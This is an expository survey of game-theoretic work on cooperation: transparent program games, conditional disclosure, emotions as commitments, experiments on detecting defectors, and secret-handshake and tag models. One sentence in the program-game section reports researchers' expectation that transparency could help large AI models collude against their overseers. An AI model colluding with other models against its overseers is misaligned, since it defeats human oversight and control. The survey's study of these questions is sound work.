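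At a caution level of 1, a program must be certain that it has met a suitable partner. Until transparency is complete, these maps give some probability to every program, including the one that always defects. The need for full transparency therefore comes from the design of the maps. A map that could rule out the defector without identifying the opponent exactly might support cooperation at a lower level of transparency.

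Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in every one. With partial transparency, the shift to full cooperation was abrupt. For programs that compared behaviour at a caution level of 0.8, no population reached full cooperation at a transparency of 0.47, but every population did at 0.48. The pattern was the same at the other caution levels and for programs that compared code.

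The change can be abrupt because any two programs either always cooperate with each other or never do. For the same reason, whether a pair of programs is in equilibrium depends only on the ranking of the four payoffs, not on the size of b relative to c. In the models with random errors, by contrast, players can cooperate with a less accurate signal when b is larger relative to c.

This pattern had exceptions at low transparency. When programs compared behaviour at a caution level of 0.9 and transparency was between 0.34 and 0.37, populations kept changing, and both players cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time. Similar cycles appeared in narrower ranges of transparency at caution levels of 0.7 and 0.8.

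Some of the results also depend on an unresolved question in logic. One program on the list cooperates only with opponents that would defect against the program that always defects. It cooperates with DUPOC, because DUPOC would search for a proof that the defector will cooperate, find none, and defect. But to prove that this program will cooperate, DUPOC must prove that its own search against the defector would fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that a search of a given length will fail can fit within that length. Duclaux and colleagues assume that it cannot, so DUPOC defects against this program.

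On the opposite assumption, the players can still cooperate fully when transparency is high, but there is no longer a single threshold. The more cautious programs also have cooperative equilibria in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above those ranges where full cooperation is impossible. An increase in transparency could therefore end cooperation before a further increase restored it. Duclaux and colleagues give no general proof that more transparency helps. Greater transparency lets programs notice more deviations, but it also changes the beliefs they receive, which may change what they do.

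The results may also differ for other sets of programs. Duclaux and colleagues tried larger and smaller lists only with full transparency. When they added two programs that each defect against only one opponent, which for one of them is DUPOC, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5 per cent. They expect greater transparency to help large AI models cooperate too, including in colluding against their overseers, but results from eight short programs provide little evidence about that.

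### Disclosing private information

Even when programs can read each other's code, the players may not know everything relevant to the game, such as how much the other player would lose by cooperating. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that earlier work on program games neglected this problem. They add a device that lets players disclose private information on conditions they set in advance.

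The running game shows why a player might want to set conditions. Suppose the second player's cost of cooperating is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and only he knows which. If it is 4, his cooperation lowers the total payoff, because it gives the first player only 3. The players could agree that she always cooperates and he cooperates only when his cost is 1. Her average payoff would then be 0.5, compared with 0 from mutual defection.

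If she accepted his word, he would always say his cost was 4, so she needs him to prove it. But once he proves it, she knows that he will not cooperate, and she would do better to defect. He can safely disclose his cost only if her program is already committed to cooperating afterwards. If his program can verify this commitment, it can disclose the cost only when the commitment is there.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with such devices. It gives conditions under which the players can reach an efficient outcome without an outside mediator, whatever their private information is. The researchers also show how to build the device into programs that read each other, which results in an approximate equilibrium.

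Players can thus choose who receives their private information, but they must still make their commitments visible. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing commitment strategies or source code may be impractical, and that players may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

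## Emotions as visible commitments

Programs can commit themselves by showing each other their code. Several economists have proposed that guilt, anger and sympathy commit people in a similar way. These feelings are often visible to others, and they make people act against their immediate interest.

The idea grew out of Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. As Reed and DeScioli (2017) explain in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Schelling showed that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind his army can't retreat, which may persuade the enemy to retreat instead. A house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer may get a better price than a calm one, if the buyer believes the seller would rather lose the sale than give in.

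Jack Hirshleifer applied this reasoning to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) gave the example of blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people who are bad at lying have an advantage when others need to trust them. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) argued that natural selection shaped love, sympathy, jealousy and rage to work as commitments. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, the book opens with a massacre in which some of the Hatfields killed some of the McCoys. The killers gained nothing at the time, but people may hesitate to harm a family that takes revenge whatever the consequences.

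Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the different roles of the emotions. Guilt keeps people from cheating when they could profit by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Sympathy might similarly keep someone helping a sick business partner after it stops being profitable. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, also looks for evolutionary reasons why people seek revenge, fall in love and have emotions they cannot control.

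### Feeling an emotion and showing it

In the earlier trust game, player 2 gains 1 by defecting if player 1 trusts him. Suppose he would give up more than 1 to avoid feeling guilty about defecting. He will then cooperate if she trusts him. If she can see this, she trusts him and each gets 1, but otherwise she walks away and both get 0. If she would have trusted him anyway, his guilt lowers his payoff by 1. Guilt therefore benefits him only if it changes what he would do and she can tell that it does.

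The same is true of anger in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose they are splitting $10 in whole dollars. A proposer who expects a calm response offers $1. If she knows that the responder would angrily reject anything below $4, she offers $4. But if he has this temper and she doesn't know it, she offers $1, he rejects it and both get nothing. Visible guilt made both players better off in the trust game, whereas visible anger only gets the responder a larger share.

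In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (2005), a review of a later book by Frank, Ken Binmore repeats his objection to Gauthier that people can neither bind themselves to act against their later wishes nor convince others that they have. Emotions help people commit, because a furious person wants to retaliate when the time comes. Convincing others is harder, because people might fake their emotions.

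### Why a display might be hard to fake

People have little or no voluntary control over some facial muscles, and Frank suggests that these muscles reveal commitments. For example, researchers who classify smiles take movement in a muscle around the eye as a sign that a smile is genuine.

Binmore replies that Charles Darwin considered this idea and rejected it, because people can learn to control their expressions by recreating the emotion in themselves, as actors and confidence tricksters do. He adds that Frank reproduced a photograph from Darwin's book without mentioning that it was the only one not posed by an actor. Faking may still be difficult for most people, but those who practise deception most are the least likely to reveal it in their faces.

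A display could also be hard to fake because of the physical effort it takes. In the trust game, being trusted is worth 1 to someone who will cooperate and 2 to someone who will defect. If a display takes everyone the same effort, any effort great enough to deter the defector will also deter the cooperator. To deter only the defector, the effort, measured in the game's payoffs, must be less than 1 for someone who feels the emotion and more than 2 for someone who does not. This might be true of rage, if shaking and shouting are exhausting to keep up without the feeling, but each emotion would need its own evidence.

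Another possible reason is that the display first served some other purpose. Reed and DeScioli say that Darwin thought expressions had mainly physiological functions, such as preparing the face to respond to challenges in the environment. If so, expressions would have been informative at first because nobody yet had a reason to fake them. Similarly, large toads have deep croaks because of their size, and rivals can use the sound to judge whom to fight. But this explains only how a display became informative, not how it stays informative once others respond to it and defectors can gain by imitating it.

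### Why some defectors remain

In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank imagines that every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Cooperators would deal only with each other, and defectors would die out because they could cheat only other defectors. In reality, investigating everyone's honesty takes effort, and Frank argues that this is why defectors survive.

Suppose, for example, that mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 4 and c = 2, with 2 added to every payoff. People meet at random. A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to find out for certain whether the person she has met is a defector. If he is, she leaves and pairs up with another cooperator who has done the same, and the rejected defectors pair up with each other.

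A cooperator who checks always ends up with another cooperator, so she earns 4 − 1 = 3. If a share h of the population cooperates, a cooperator who does not check earns 4h on average. Checking is worthwhile when h is below 0.75.

| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 80% | Trust everyone | 3.2 | 5.2 |
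| 90% | Trust everyone | 3.6 | 5.6 |

If the more successful type becomes more common, the share of cooperators in the population rises when it is below 75 per cent and falls when it is above, so it settles at 75 per cent. At that point, cooperators earn 3 whether or not they check. Defectors also earn 3 if two-thirds of the cooperators check, so neither type has an advantage. This stability assumes that cooperators quickly adjust how often they check. If they were slow to adjust, their share might keep swinging above and below 75 per cent.

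Defectors never disappear, because without them cooperators would have no reason to check, and a new defector would get 6 from every partner. The share of defectors is k/b, where k is the inspection cost, as long as k is less than b − c. Reducing k to 0.4 in this example would lower their share to 10 per cent. In the running game, where b is 3, a third of the population would be defectors if inspection cost 1. Frank likewise concludes that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors there will be.

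In the example, even rare cooperators can easily find partners, because each takes only a single deduction from her payoff however few cooperators there are. Suppose instead that each stranger she checks reduces her payoff by 1. If h is the share of cooperators, she needs 1/h checks on average and earns 4 − 1/h, which is never more than the 4h she would get by trusting the first stranger. Cooperators therefore have no reason to check, and defectors take over. If each check reduces her payoff by 0.5, cooperators settle at about 85 per cent of the population if they start above 25 per cent, but die out if they start below it.

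Defectors can also survive when looking is free but character shows imperfectly. Suppose that everyone makes an impression that others can score. Cooperators score higher on average, but the scores overlap, so some defectors seem more honest than some cooperators. Let C(s) and D(s) be how common a score s is among cooperators and defectors. The probability that someone with score s is a cooperator is

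hC(s) / [hC(s) + (1 − h)D(s)].

If a cooperator gets 2 when no deal takes place, she should accept a stranger only if the probability that the stranger is honest is at least slightly above one half. The threshold exceeds one half because another cooperator might turn her down, whereas a defector never would. As cooperators become more common, the same score implies a higher probability of honesty. Cooperators therefore accept people who make a worse impression, including more defectors.

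If both sets of scores follow bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart, the population settles at about 84 per cent cooperators. A cooperator then accepts nearly all the other cooperators she meets, but also more than 40 per cent of the defectors. Gauthier treated the chances of recognition and exploitation as fixed, whereas in this model both rise as cooperators become less careful.

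### Which emotions are worth having

*Mental equilibrium and strategic emotions* (Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, 2017) models emotions as if players chose them. A player's emotions determine how much she likes each outcome. In a mental equilibrium, the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium given their emotions, and no player could get a higher material payoff by having different emotions.

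In the running game, suppose each player would give up more than 1 to avoid the guilt of defecting against a cooperator, but would feel no guilt about defecting against a defector. Both can then cooperate and get 2. If one player lost her guilt, she would defect, the other would defect in response, and she would get 0. These feelings are therefore in equilibrium, provided neither player randomises. Guilt about every defection would not be in equilibrium, because a player who lost it could defect and get 3 from a partner who still cooperated. As in a program game, each player responds to what the other is like, so the definition assumes that emotions are visible.

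A moderate emotion can be more useful than a strong one. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) study partners who promise each other how much effort they will put into a joint project. They find that evolution tends to favour people who feel a moderate level of psychological discomfort when they break a promise. If breaking a promise doesn't bother them at all, their promises are worthless. But if both partners always do almost exactly what they promised, each gains by promising a little less than the other, and neither ends up promising much.

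### Angry faces and promises

*Credible Threats* (2025) proposes that threats work by interacting with beliefs and emotions, and that they can have large effects where standard theory predicts none. In the ultimatum game, for example, standard theory predicts that a responder's demands will make no difference, because he will accept any positive offer once it is made.

Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment that tested whether anger makes such threats more believable. Participants proposed how to split a dollar after seeing a message and a short video from the responder, who was actually an actress. She demanded either 50 or 70 per cent, with an angry or a neutral face. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry. Anger made no difference when she demanded 50 per cent, which was believable anyway because people often reject offers below half.

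The angry face therefore seems to have made a doubtful threat more credible, rather than simply making proposers more generous. But the result also supports Binmore's objection, because an actress persuaded proposers to pay more by sending a preset message.

Sad faces had a similar effect in another experiment. Participants shared about 17 cents with a partner who looked sad when she claimed to have lost her catch of fish in a storm, and about 11 cents if her face was neutral. When the experimenters confirmed that she had lost the fish, the sad face no longer made a difference.

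The evidence on promises is weaker. Reed and colleagues filmed people talking before they played a Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true whether or not the smiles moved the muscle around the eye, so a smile could be informative without that involuntary movement. The people who saw the smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. They may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and taken advantage. Reed and DeScioli also mention studies of how guilt, blushing and apologies help repair trust, but these concern what happens after someone has broken it.

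Guilt may also fail when the temptation is large. Someone who would give up at most $1 to avoid feeling guilty will resist stealing 50 cents but not $5. Binmore cites a 1995 survey of experiments in which inexperienced players often began by cooperating, but defected more as they gained experience or the payoffs rose, until about 90 per cent were defecting.

### Reputation and the earnings of selfish players

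Reputation could explain much of the same behaviour even if emotions were not visible. An honest trader attracts customers, and a vengeful family deters attackers, even if nobody can read their faces. However, many people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. One explanation is that such meetings used to be so rare that people never evolved to treat them differently from repeated ones. But people in experiments cooperate more when another round is likely, so they can evidently tell the difference.

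Reputation also depends on others finding out what someone has done. A person who is honest only out of prudence will cheat when he is sure nobody will discover it, and his record will look as good as that of someone with a conscience. An employer who wants to leave him alone with the cash therefore needs to know how he would feel about stealing it. Emotions may also help people build a reputation, because guilt is unpleasant immediately, while the rewards of honesty may take years to arrive.

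Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher raised a different objection in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). In biology, a green beard is a visible mark that lets altruists recognise one another. Fehr and Fischbacher found that people predicted choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. They concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players.

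The objection is serious by Frank's own standard. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), he says that economists should assume unselfish tastes only if they can plausibly show that such tastes do not put people at a disadvantage in competing for resources. But the theory also requires that cooperators can act on their predictions. In the numerical example, defectors earn more whenever cooperators trust everyone, and lose this advantage only when enough cooperators check their partners and avoid defectors. An experiment that gave players no way to avoid a partner they distrusted would not test this part of the theory.

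*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank against other critics of his green-beard model. It separates the model, which concerns behaviour and its effects on fitness, from an explanation based on immediate causes such as emotions. The distinction matters because the immediate cause affects how hard a display is to fake. If the same emotion produces both the display and the cooperative behaviour, a defector has to produce the display without the behaviour that normally accompanies it. An actor can do this for the length of a performance, but sustaining it with a business partner or spouse may be much harder.

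## How well people detect cooperators and defectors

Frank's theory of visible emotions requires cooperators to recognise each other often enough to avoid defectors. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this ability by having 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. Everyone knew that a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Each person then predicted what the other two would do. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) puts the accuracy of these predictions at 11 percentage points above chance.

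### From accuracy to detection and false alarms

A percentage of correct predictions means little without the base rate, which here is the share of people who cooperate. If 80 per cent of people cooperate, a judge who always predicts cooperation is right 80 per cent of the time but never detects a defector.

Base rates of cooperation also vary. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as that payoff increased, and players' beliefs about cooperation rates followed the actual rates closely. People can therefore predict cooperation rates fairly well from the payoffs, without learning anything about the other player.

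To know whether detection could deter defectors, we need the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. A judge now flags people by predicting that they will defect. If h is the share of cooperators, her accuracy is

A = h(1 − f) + (1 − h)d.

Researchers often compare A with A₀, the accuracy she would get by predicting defection just as often but at random. The difference is

A − A₀ = 2h(1 − h)(d − f),

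so dividing it by 2h(1 − h) gives d − f. Since 2h(1 − h) is never more than 1/2, an accuracy 11 points above chance means that d exceeded f by at least 0.22 in Frank's experiment. If we also know how often the judges predicted defection, we can work out d and f separately.

Belot and colleagues object to this definition of chance, because a judge who always guesses the more common choice does better than one who guesses at random. They say that Frank's participants did not beat this rule. That is a fair objection to calling the predictions good, but a signal that fails this test can still deter defectors. Suppose 80 per cent of people cooperate, d is 0.4 and f is 0.1. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as if she always predicted cooperation. But if she cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, these rates are just enough to deter defection in the running game.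 She cooperates with 90 per cent of cooperators and 60 per cent of defectors, so a player who defects loses a third of her cooperation, or (d − f)/(1 − f).

### Conversations before an announced game

In *We can see inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay combined Frank's experiment with similar ones by Jeannette Brosig and by Reed and colleagues, and with three of their own. In all six experiments, students who knew they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma talked to each other and then predicted each other's choices.

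| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 99 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 11 points above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, pairs | Odds ratio 2.6 |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 10 minutes, pairs | Above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | Odds ratio 0.9 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Odds ratio 2.2 |
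| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, pairs or groups of 3 | Odds ratio 4.0 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a judge predicts cooperation when judging a cooperator, divided by the odds that she predicts it when judging a defector. A ratio of 1 means she cannot tell them apart. The combined estimate for the six experiments was 2.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). These figures exclude people who openly said they would defect, since their partners had nothing to detect.

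The results varied more between experiments than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may judge each other less accurately in larger groups, which might explain the failure of their first study. In their third study, which had the highest odds ratio, the other players learned what each person had chosen. The researchers saw no clear reason why this would make predictions more accurate. Without that study, the combined estimate is still 2.0.

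An odds ratio is compatible with many pairs of d and f, because a judge can be more or less suspicious. If R is the odds ratio, the share of a judge's cooperation that a defector loses is

(d − f)/(1 − f) = (R − 1)f / [1 + (R − 1)f].

Suppose judges with an odds ratio of 2.2 wrongly suspect 20 per cent of cooperators. They then detect 35 per cent of defectors, so a defector receives 19 per cent less cooperation than a cooperator does. The running game requires this loss to be a third. To reach that, the judges would have to suspect 42 per cent of cooperators, assuming that the odds ratio stayed the same as they became more suspicious. Two cooperators who met would then earn 1.16 each on average, instead of 2. If the true odds ratio is 1.3, at the bottom of the confidence interval, no amount of suspicion produces the required loss. If it is 3.6, at the top, the judges need to suspect about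 20 per cent of cooperators.

In the games that Frank, Brosig and Reed used, b was only twice c. Judges whose accuracy matched the combined odds ratio would have had to suspect 84 per cent of cooperators to make defection unprofitable. Accurate detection therefore cannot explain why people cooperated in those games. The players may have cared about the other player or about keeping their word, or they may have overestimated how well others could read them.

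It is also unclear whether the judges were reading each other at all. *Altruists with Green Beards* argues that choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma are predictable because many people cooperate if they expect the other player to. After a conversation, two such people may both expect cooperation, and then both cooperate and both predict correctly. Each could predict correctly just by assuming that the other will choose as she does. If the two players' choices have a correlation of 0.2 and both cooperate equally often, this assumption alone makes d − f equal to 0.2. But it doesn't protect a player from someone who encourages her to expect cooperation and then defects.

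### Small talk before a surprise game

In everyday life, people often form impressions of each other before they know they will have a chance to cooperate. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three, without telling them that a game would follow. Each student then received $3 for each of the other two group members and chose whether to keep it or transfer it to that person. The experimenters doubled any money transferred, so the benefit b was $6 and the cost c was $3. Students cooperated in 66 per cent of these decisions.

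The students then guessed how the others had treated them and earned $1 for each correct guess. They were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance. These figures imply a d of 0.43 and an f of 0.42, so the students suspected cooperators almost as often as defectors. They did no better when they guessed how the other two had treated each other.

The students probably had consistent tendencies to cooperate or defect that others could have detected, because more than 90 per cent made the same choice towards both partners. But about 87 per cent of their guesses matched their own choice towards the person they were judging. Manson and colleagues note that the students guessed after choosing, so they may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices. Reed's participants, who did better than chance, made their predictions before choosing.

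Another difference is that, during the conversation, nobody in the small-talk experiment could have been planning to defect. Nervousness or guilt might give away a planned defection, but these students could reveal only what sort of people they were. Their partners could misjudge even that. When the researchers controlled for the partners' own choices, they found that partners thought students with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a tendency to manipulate others, were more likely to cooperate.

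David DeSteno and colleagues had earlier reported more success with a surprise game. Strangers who talked in person predicted each other's choices better than strangers who chatted online. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces gave less to their partners. In a second experiment, participants expected less generosity from a robot when it made these gestures. Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures, using instructions from DeSteno, and found that they predicted neither who would defect nor whom others would expect to defect.

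### Photographs and recordings

People watching a video can concentrate on the people in it because they don't have to take part in the conversation. Manson and colleagues showed their recordings to 70 viewers who didn't yet know they would have to predict anything. These viewers made 228 correct guesses out of 409, compared with about 210 expected by chance. This implies a d of 0.52 and an f of 0.42, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also came entirely from viewers who judged people of the opposite sex, a pattern the researchers had not predicted. Another 35 viewers knew about the game before they watched, and their guesses were close to chance.

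Two viewers of the same conversation agreed on whom to suspect no more often than chance would predict. If defectors had given a visible sign that most people could read, viewers would have tended to suspect the same people.

Photographs give even less information. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2013 that people could judge trustworthiness slightly better than chance from pictures cropped to the face, but not from ordinary passport-style pictures that included hair and clothing. The extra detail may have distracted them. Photographs taken while people are deciding whether to cooperate seem to be more useful than those taken in a neutral setting, though Sylwester and colleagues found that short videos of players talking before a game could be more useful still. Sparks and colleagues note that judges who never met the players tended to be less accurate, and they include an experiment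 by Vogt, Efferson and Fehr (2013) among their examples.

Research on lying gives similar results. Belot and colleagues cite a review by Aldert Vrij, who found that people without special training correctly classified statements as true or false about 54 per cent of the time. If half the statements were lies, d was only 0.08 higher than f. Most of these experiments told people when to lie, however, so the liars may have felt little guilt that others could notice.

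### Promises on television

Belot and colleagues avoided this problem by using a Dutch television show on which contestants chose for themselves whether to deceive each other. At the end of each episode, two contestants spoke to each other in front of the audience, then each decided whether to share or grab a prize, typically about €1,700. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took it all, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. A contestant facing a grabber therefore lost nothing by sharing, unlike in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

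Across 69 episodes, contestants shared 43 per cent of the time. The researchers showed selected episodes to 169 people, who estimated the probability that each contestant would share and earned more for accurate estimates. When asked about the show as a whole, they guessed the rate of sharing exactly. But their estimates for the contestants they watched averaged 52 per cent, so they trusted particular people more than they trusted contestants in general.

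The viewers' final estimates were 7 percentage points higher for contestants who shared than for those who grabbed. If a viewer cooperated with each contestant with a probability equal to her estimate, f would be 0.44 and d would be 0.51, and a defector would receive an eighth less cooperation than a cooperator. When Belot and colleagues converted the estimates into simple predictions of share or grab, the predictions were right only 52 per cent of the time. Always predicting grab would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

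The contestants' statements were much more informative than the viewers realised. The table below uses the numbers of contestants implied by the reported percentages.

| What the contestant said | Contestants | Share who kept to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to share without being asked | 45 | 73% |
| Promised only when the host asked | 19 | 26% |
| Made no explicit promise | 74 | 28% |

A viewer who trusted only people who volunteered a promise would have judged 72 per cent of the contestants correctly. This rule has an f of only 0.44, because many people who shared made no voluntary promise, but its d is 0.85. After a voluntary promise, the viewers became only about 5 percentage points more trusting relative to contestants who made no promise, although the true difference was about 45 points. They also could not tell which voluntary promises were lies.

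Belot and colleagues conclude that viewers could spot lies when the host's question took a contestant by surprise. After contestants made a promise in reply to the host, viewers' average estimate rose from 43 to 53 per cent for those who were telling the truth and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for those who were lying. But this left the two groups with almost the same estimate. Only about five contestants made an honest promise in reply to the host, and viewers may simply have corrected an initial misjudgment of them.

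### What these detection rates could support

The next table shows how much of a judge's cooperation a defector would lose if the judge acted on each kind of information, and how large the benefit b would have to be, relative to the cost c, to make cooperating worthwhile. The row for announced games assumes that judges suspect 20 per cent of cooperators.

| What the judge goes on | d | f | Cooperation a defector loses | Benefit required |
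|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in small talk | 0.43 | 0.42 | 2% | About 60c |
| Watching small talk on video, unaware of the game | 0.52 | 0.42 | 17% | 6c |
| Watching television contestants | 0.51 | 0.44 | 13% | 8c |
| Talking before an announced game | 0.35 | 0.20 | 19% | 5c |
| Trusting only voluntary promises | 0.85 | 0.44 | 73% | 1.4c |

People seem to detect defectors best when they have talked face to face about a choice that both know is coming. Even then, their impressions could probably sustain cooperation only when its cost is small compared with the benefit. In the running game, where b is 3c, only the rule about voluntary promises would be accurate enough. But contestants' promises had no measurable effect on what their opponents did, so defectors gained little by making them. If players began to cooperate only with people who volunteered a promise, defectors would have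 good reason to volunteer one too.

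## Defectors who imitate cooperative signals

In models by economists and biologists, cooperation based on a signal collapses when defectors copy the signal, as contestants on the television show might copy voluntary promises. Cooperators can sometimes start again with a new signal.

### The secret handshake

Suppose everyone in a large population defects in the running game, where b is 3 and c is 1, and so earns 0. A few mutants then appear, which in these models means players with a new strategy, whether they inherited it or thought of it themselves. The mutants display a signal that nobody else uses or reacts to. They cooperate with anyone who displays it and defect against everyone else. They get 0 from the defectors, who cannot exploit them, and 2 from each other. If they make up 10 per cent of the population, they average 0.2 while the defectors still earn 0, so they spread until almost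 everyone signals and cooperates.

A mimic can now display the signal and defect, which gets him 3 from each cooperator. If mimics make up a share m of the population and cooperators the rest, cooperators average 2 − 3m and mimics average 3 − 3m. Mimics always earn 1 more because they avoid the cost of cooperating. They therefore take over, and everyone earns 0 again.

Cooperators can recover by adopting a new signal. They treat users of the old signal as outsiders, so they again get 2 from each other and 0 from everyone else. Cooperators who switched while the old signal still worked would have failed, because they would have got 0 from players who were getting 2 from each other.

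Arthur Robson introduced the secret handshake in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He studied games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that do better than any rare alternative once nearly everyone follows them. If one of these strategies yields a lower payoff than another, mutants can displace it by using a signal that does not reduce their payoff. For example, suppose two hunters who hunt a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who hunts a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare always gets 1. In a population of hare hunters, signallers can hunt stags with each other and hares with everyone else. Once they have taken over, nobody gains by copying the signal and hunting hares, because that yields 1 instead of 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, so a handshake can start cooperation, but defectors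 who copy the signal can then exploit the cooperators and spread.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that the share of time such a population cooperates approaches one half as mutations become extremely rare. The version published in 2001 claims only that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time". When mutations are this rare, most of the time passes between successful mutants, so the share depends on how long a mimic takes to arrive compared with a new handshake. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It was generally more common when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when the gain from defecting alone was small, but in some cases raising the payoff from defecting alone led to more cooperation.

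Sending Wiseman and Yilankaya's signal can lower a player's payoff, which makes a handshake harder to start. If it lowers the payoff by 0.2 in the running game, signallers do better than defectors only when they make up more than 10 per cent of the population, so the first few have to spread by luck. But this loss also helps make old signals usable again. After mimics take over, they all lose 0.2 without gaining anything, so defectors who do not signal replace them, and cooperators could then reuse the signal. If signalling does not lower payoffs, defectors may keep doing it, and Heller and Mohlin (2019) note in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that handshakes have difficulty when the existing population already uses every available signal.

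### Tags and the behaviour linked to them

*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) models the signals as coloured tags. Each player has one of K colours, and either cooperates or defects with players of the same colour. Players of different colours get 0 from each other. From time to time a player compares payoffs with another and tends to copy whoever earns more, but occasionally a player mutates instead.

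In one simulation with 50 players and b twice c, red defectors invaded a population of red cooperators after about 24 chances per player to copy someone. Cooperation returned with blue tags after about 90 chances per player, and blue defectors invaded after about 120.

Two kinds of mutation drive this cycle. Mutations at rate u change a player's behaviour but not the tag, and so can turn a red cooperator into a red defector. Mutations at rate v change both at once, and so can turn a red defector into a blue cooperator. Traulsen and Nowak assume that mutations are rare and that differences in payoff only slightly affect whom players copy. In a large population, cooperators are then more common than defectors on average over time if

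b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

This follows from comparing cooperators and defectors when each make up half the population, as in Levine and Pesendorfer's condition for imitation. If both have the same colour, cooperators in the running game average 0.5 and defectors 1.5, so cooperators are behind by 1. If they have different colours, cooperators average 1 and defectors 0, so cooperators are ahead by 1. Cooperators are therefore more common overall only if v is greater than u.

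The relative size of u and v depends on how closely the tag is linked to behaviour. Traulsen and Nowak think that people who learn from each other might switch between all combinations of tag and behaviour at about the same rate. There are K − 1 other colours to switch to, so v is then K − 1 times u, and the condition becomes

b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

The running game needs at least three colours. With very many colours, cooperators are more common than defectors whenever b is greater than c. Traulsen and Nowak compare this to file-sharing networks, where some members contribute good files and others only download. A network can admit only acquaintances of existing members, but if downloaders eventually get in and sharing breaks down, the contributors have to start a new network.

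Cooperation is much harder to sustain if one gene determines the tag and a separate gene determines behaviour, because changing both at once requires two mutations. Suppose ten genetic sites determine the tag, one determines behaviour, and each mutates one time in a thousand. Sustaining cooperation then requires b to be about 200 times c. If a single gene determines both, whether cooperation can be sustained depends on how many of the sites that affect behaviour also affect the tag. In the running game, more than half must affect both.

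William Hamilton imagined a gene of this kind, which produces both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. Traulsen and Nowak cite a real example in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single-celled organism whose cells gather into one body when food runs out. The gene makes a cell stick to other cells that carry it, so stickiness is both the mark and the help. A cell cannot cheat because it cannot show that it is sticky without sticking to the others.

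A looser link between tag and behaviour can favour cooperation. In a 2006 model by Jansen and van Baalen, players interact with their neighbours, and different genes determine tag and behaviour. *Evolution of joint cooperation under phenotypic variations* reports that a tight link in this model kept the number of tags low, which in turn kept altruism low. When the link was somewhat looser, many tags coexisted and altruism was common. A mimic can exploit only neighbours who share its tag, so having many tags limits the damage. Traulsen and Nowak point out that this relies on spatial structure. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the mutation rates in Jansen and van Baalen's model would not let cooperators dominate.

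A new colour does not protect cooperators if defectors of every colour are already present. This happens when the population is very large, so that old types take a long time to die out, or when mutations are frequent. Traulsen and Nowak's simulations show that cooperation can still evolve with frequent mutations, but the benefit of cooperation, b, has to be larger relative to its cost, c.

### Preferences that others sometimes see

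Economists have studied the same problem with preferences in place of tags. In their models, people act on their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. A dislike of cheating can therefore spread if others can see it, as with visible guilt in the trust game.

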